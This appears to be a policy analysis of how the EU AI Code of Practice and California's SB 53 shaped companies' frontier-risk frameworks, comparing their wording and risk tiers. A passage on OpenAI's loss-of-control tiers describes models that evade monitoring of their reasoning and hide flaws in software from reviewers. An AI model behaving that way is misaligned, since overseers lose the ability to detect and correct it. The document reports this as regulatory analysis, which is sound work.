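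This last criterion allowed company practice to influence the list indirectly, because a danger that companies had already tested for was easier to include than one that nobody had tried to measure. Automated AI research is the most likely example. The G7 code had mentioned only models "training other models", but by November 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for automated research, and the first draft listed it separately.

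Hugging Face noticed a similar influence on how the drafters treated loss of control. It complained of bias, because most of the research they cited for this risk came from developers whose success depends on how capable their models appear.

Part of the EU's description of these dangers also comes from promises the companies made. In the White House commitments of July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, promised to test whether their systems could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons, and to test for cyber capabilities such as "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". Nearly the same wording appears in the G7 code and in recital 110 of the AI Act, the passage on international approaches that the Code cites. The final Code, published two years after the commitments, also refers to "lowering the barriers to entry", "vulnerability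 discovery" and "operational use".

Some of the drafters had worked on the earlier lists. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group on governance, helped write the May 2023 paper that named nine dangerous capabilities. The second draft's list of capabilities to consider includes most of the nine, such as long-horizon planning, self-replication and persuasion. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, later led the 2026 paper on open problems in managing frontier AI risk.

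The drafters may in turn have influenced how companies explain their lists. In December 2024 their criteria included whether harm happens fast, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether a developer can assess the risk. OpenAI published similar criteria four months later, and the Frontier Model Forum six months later. The wording differs, and OpenAI credited Meta's framework, so this is weak evidence of borrowing. But the companies' published criteria cannot be assumed to have come first.

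Under the second draft, companies also had to keep their frameworks up to date by taking into account "other Frameworks or similar policies that are publicly available". A company following this rule would have to read its rivals' policies, and imitating them would become a way to comply. The example framework that METR (2025) last updated in August 2025 has a similar effect, because METR based it mainly on the EU Code and secondly on its own survey of company policies. A developer that adapts this text would be following both the law and its competitors' policies.

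### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is the clearest case of compliance. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". It serves as the company's required framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework still describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

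The new document covers exactly the four risks specified in the EU Code. The table compares the wording.

| Subject | EU Code, July 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | "release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials" | The same words |
| Cyber offence | "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling" | The same words |
| Loss of control | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | The same words |
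| Harmful manipulation | "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | "strategic distortion of human behavior" |

The Code's definition of CBRN risk has 44 words, and OpenAI keeps 41 of them in the same order. It replaces "from" with "of" and "This includes" with "such as by". In the cyber definition, it makes the same two changes and drops the example of critical infrastructure. OpenAI names the Code as one of the texts it is complying with, so readers don't have to infer the source from the wording.

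OpenAI departed further from the Code on loss of control, partly because it was combining two laws. Its summary of the risk begins with the Code's idea of a model that nobody can direct or shut down, then adds California's list of autonomous crimes. A later section repeats the Code's explanation of how people might lose control but leaves out self-replication, self-reasoning, resistance to changed goals and power-seeking. It also mentions self-improvement twice in one sentence, which looks like an editing mistake.

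OpenAI defines manipulation more narrowly than the Code does. Its definition concentrates on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It leaves out changes in belief that don't affect behaviour, as well as the Code's references to important decision-makers, personalised targeting and people who don't realise they are being influenced. The definition fits OpenAI's existing work investigating influence operations on its products.

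OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no table of risk tiers for it, although it has three tiers for each of the other risks. Under the Code's rule, which METR quotes in its survey, companies must define measurable tiers for every systemic risk they identify, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public document does not do this for manipulation, but it is only a summary, and the full version that goes to the EU's AI Office could contain more.

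OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before release. The anonymous position paper had made much the same argument for removing manipulation from the Code. The drafters kept it in, but OpenAI could still apply the reasoning when it decided how to comply. Regulators have shown some interest in this approach. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed in July 2026 how information about real-world use could support risk assessments. But the AI Office presented this information only as a complement to pre-release tests.

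OpenAI's main framework, the Preparedness Framework, fits poorly with the idea that companies anticipate the law. All three drafts of the Code listed manipulation among the risks that companies had to assess. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, and five weeks later, on 15 April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. A company trying to keep its list in line with expected law would have kept the category. OpenAI restored it only in a separate document, after the duty had taken effect.

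### What other companies did

Anthropic also keeps its legal duties in a separate document from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering CBRN threats, cyber offence, and sabotage and loss of control. Two months later, it rewrote the voluntary policy, and the current version no longer lists cyber operations, although the compliance framework covered them.

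Separate documents give a company more freedom to change its voluntary list, because a category removed from that list stays in the company's legal framework. This may have made it easier for Anthropic to drop cyber operations, though Anthropic has not given that as a reason. Keeping the two separate also means the law can make companies' compliance documents more alike while their voluntary frameworks diverge.

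Other companies changed their main frameworks or kept their existing lists. The table compares what they did with their position on the Code.

| Company | Position on the EU Code | What it did about the newer categories |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed | Added harmful manipulation in September 2025 |
| Microsoft | Signed | Added harmful manipulation and loss of control in February 2026 |
| Amazon | Signed | Had neither category in December 2025 |
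| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Had loss of control but not manipulation in December 2025 |
| Meta | Refused to sign | Added loss of control, but not manipulation, in April 2026 |
| Mistral | Signed | Has published no framework |

The differences between companies' lists are consistent with companies choosing risks to comply with the law. Manipulation is the best test, since the EU requires companies to assess it and California does not. Google and Microsoft signed the Code and added manipulation to their lists within eight months of the Code's publication. Meta refused to sign and did not add it. Meta's revised list, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyber attack and loss of control, is much closer to California's definition than to the EU's.

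Amazon and xAI fit this explanation less well. Both accepted the safety chapter, but neither listed manipulation in its main framework by December 2025. They may have covered it elsewhere, as OpenAI later did. Google DeepMind had research on manipulation going back to the 2023 paper, and presented its new threshold as a response to emerging risks rather than to regulation. Even if the company had already been considering the danger, the Code could have affected when it added the threshold.

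Mistral has no public framework, but it may still be complying with the Code. Signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, but the duty to publish them is weaker. CDT had criticised the third draft for requiring publication only where it was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which made secrecy the default. Outsiders can therefore compare only the companies that publish by choice or because another law requires it, and they cannot check whether Mistral has copied the Code's four risks word for word.

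### New tests or new paperwork?

For weapons and cyber attack, OpenAI's legal document mostly relabels existing thresholds. Its Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical threats have the same content as "High" and "Critical", respectively, in the Preparedness Framework. The upper two cyber tiers also follow the older levels closely, although Tier 2 now specifies help to "small organizations".

OpenAI's thresholds stayed nearly the same even though they were now meant to prevent a much smaller harm. Its legal document, following California, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyber attack that destroyed $2 billion of property would be a catastrophe under the legal definition but would fall far below OpenAI's own. If OpenAI had derived its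 thresholds from the smaller harm, some of them would probably have been lower. The close match suggests that it fitted the old thresholds to the new law.

The law seems to have added the most on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework sets no thresholds for abilities such as undermining safeguards, but the legal document has three tiers. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. One example is a model that hides flaws in software so well that expert reviewers miss them. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading control.

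OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. They seem to require both skill and stealth, so a model that could do the work of an expert researcher but could not hide its actions might rate "High" for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework without reaching Tier 2 in the legal one. Still, the tiers commit OpenAI to a description that its staff can test models against, which it did not have before. It now estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, as it does for CBRN and cyber attack, but does not yet do so for manipulation.

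The law changed OpenAI's procedures more than its list of tracked risks. The company now reviews its legal framework at least once a year, publishes material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. These procedures don't require a new category, though they could make it harder to ignore a neglected one.

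The Code can also reduce testing. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an earlier one if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This saves effort on minor updates, but it depends on the benchmarks covering the right abilities. If tests for manipulation are poor, as OpenAI's description of the field suggests, a model that is newly good at manipulation could look no more dangerous than its predecessor.

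SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise in their legal documents. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under the law, and California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, so a detailed promise there is riskier than the same promise in a voluntary policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for protection against a misaligned model when cyber capability is "High". OpenAI and its critics disputed this rule in February 2026. The legal framework that OpenAI published three months later has no equivalent rule for Tier 2 cyber models. It promises "appropriate safety mitigations", and OpenAI decides what is appropriate.
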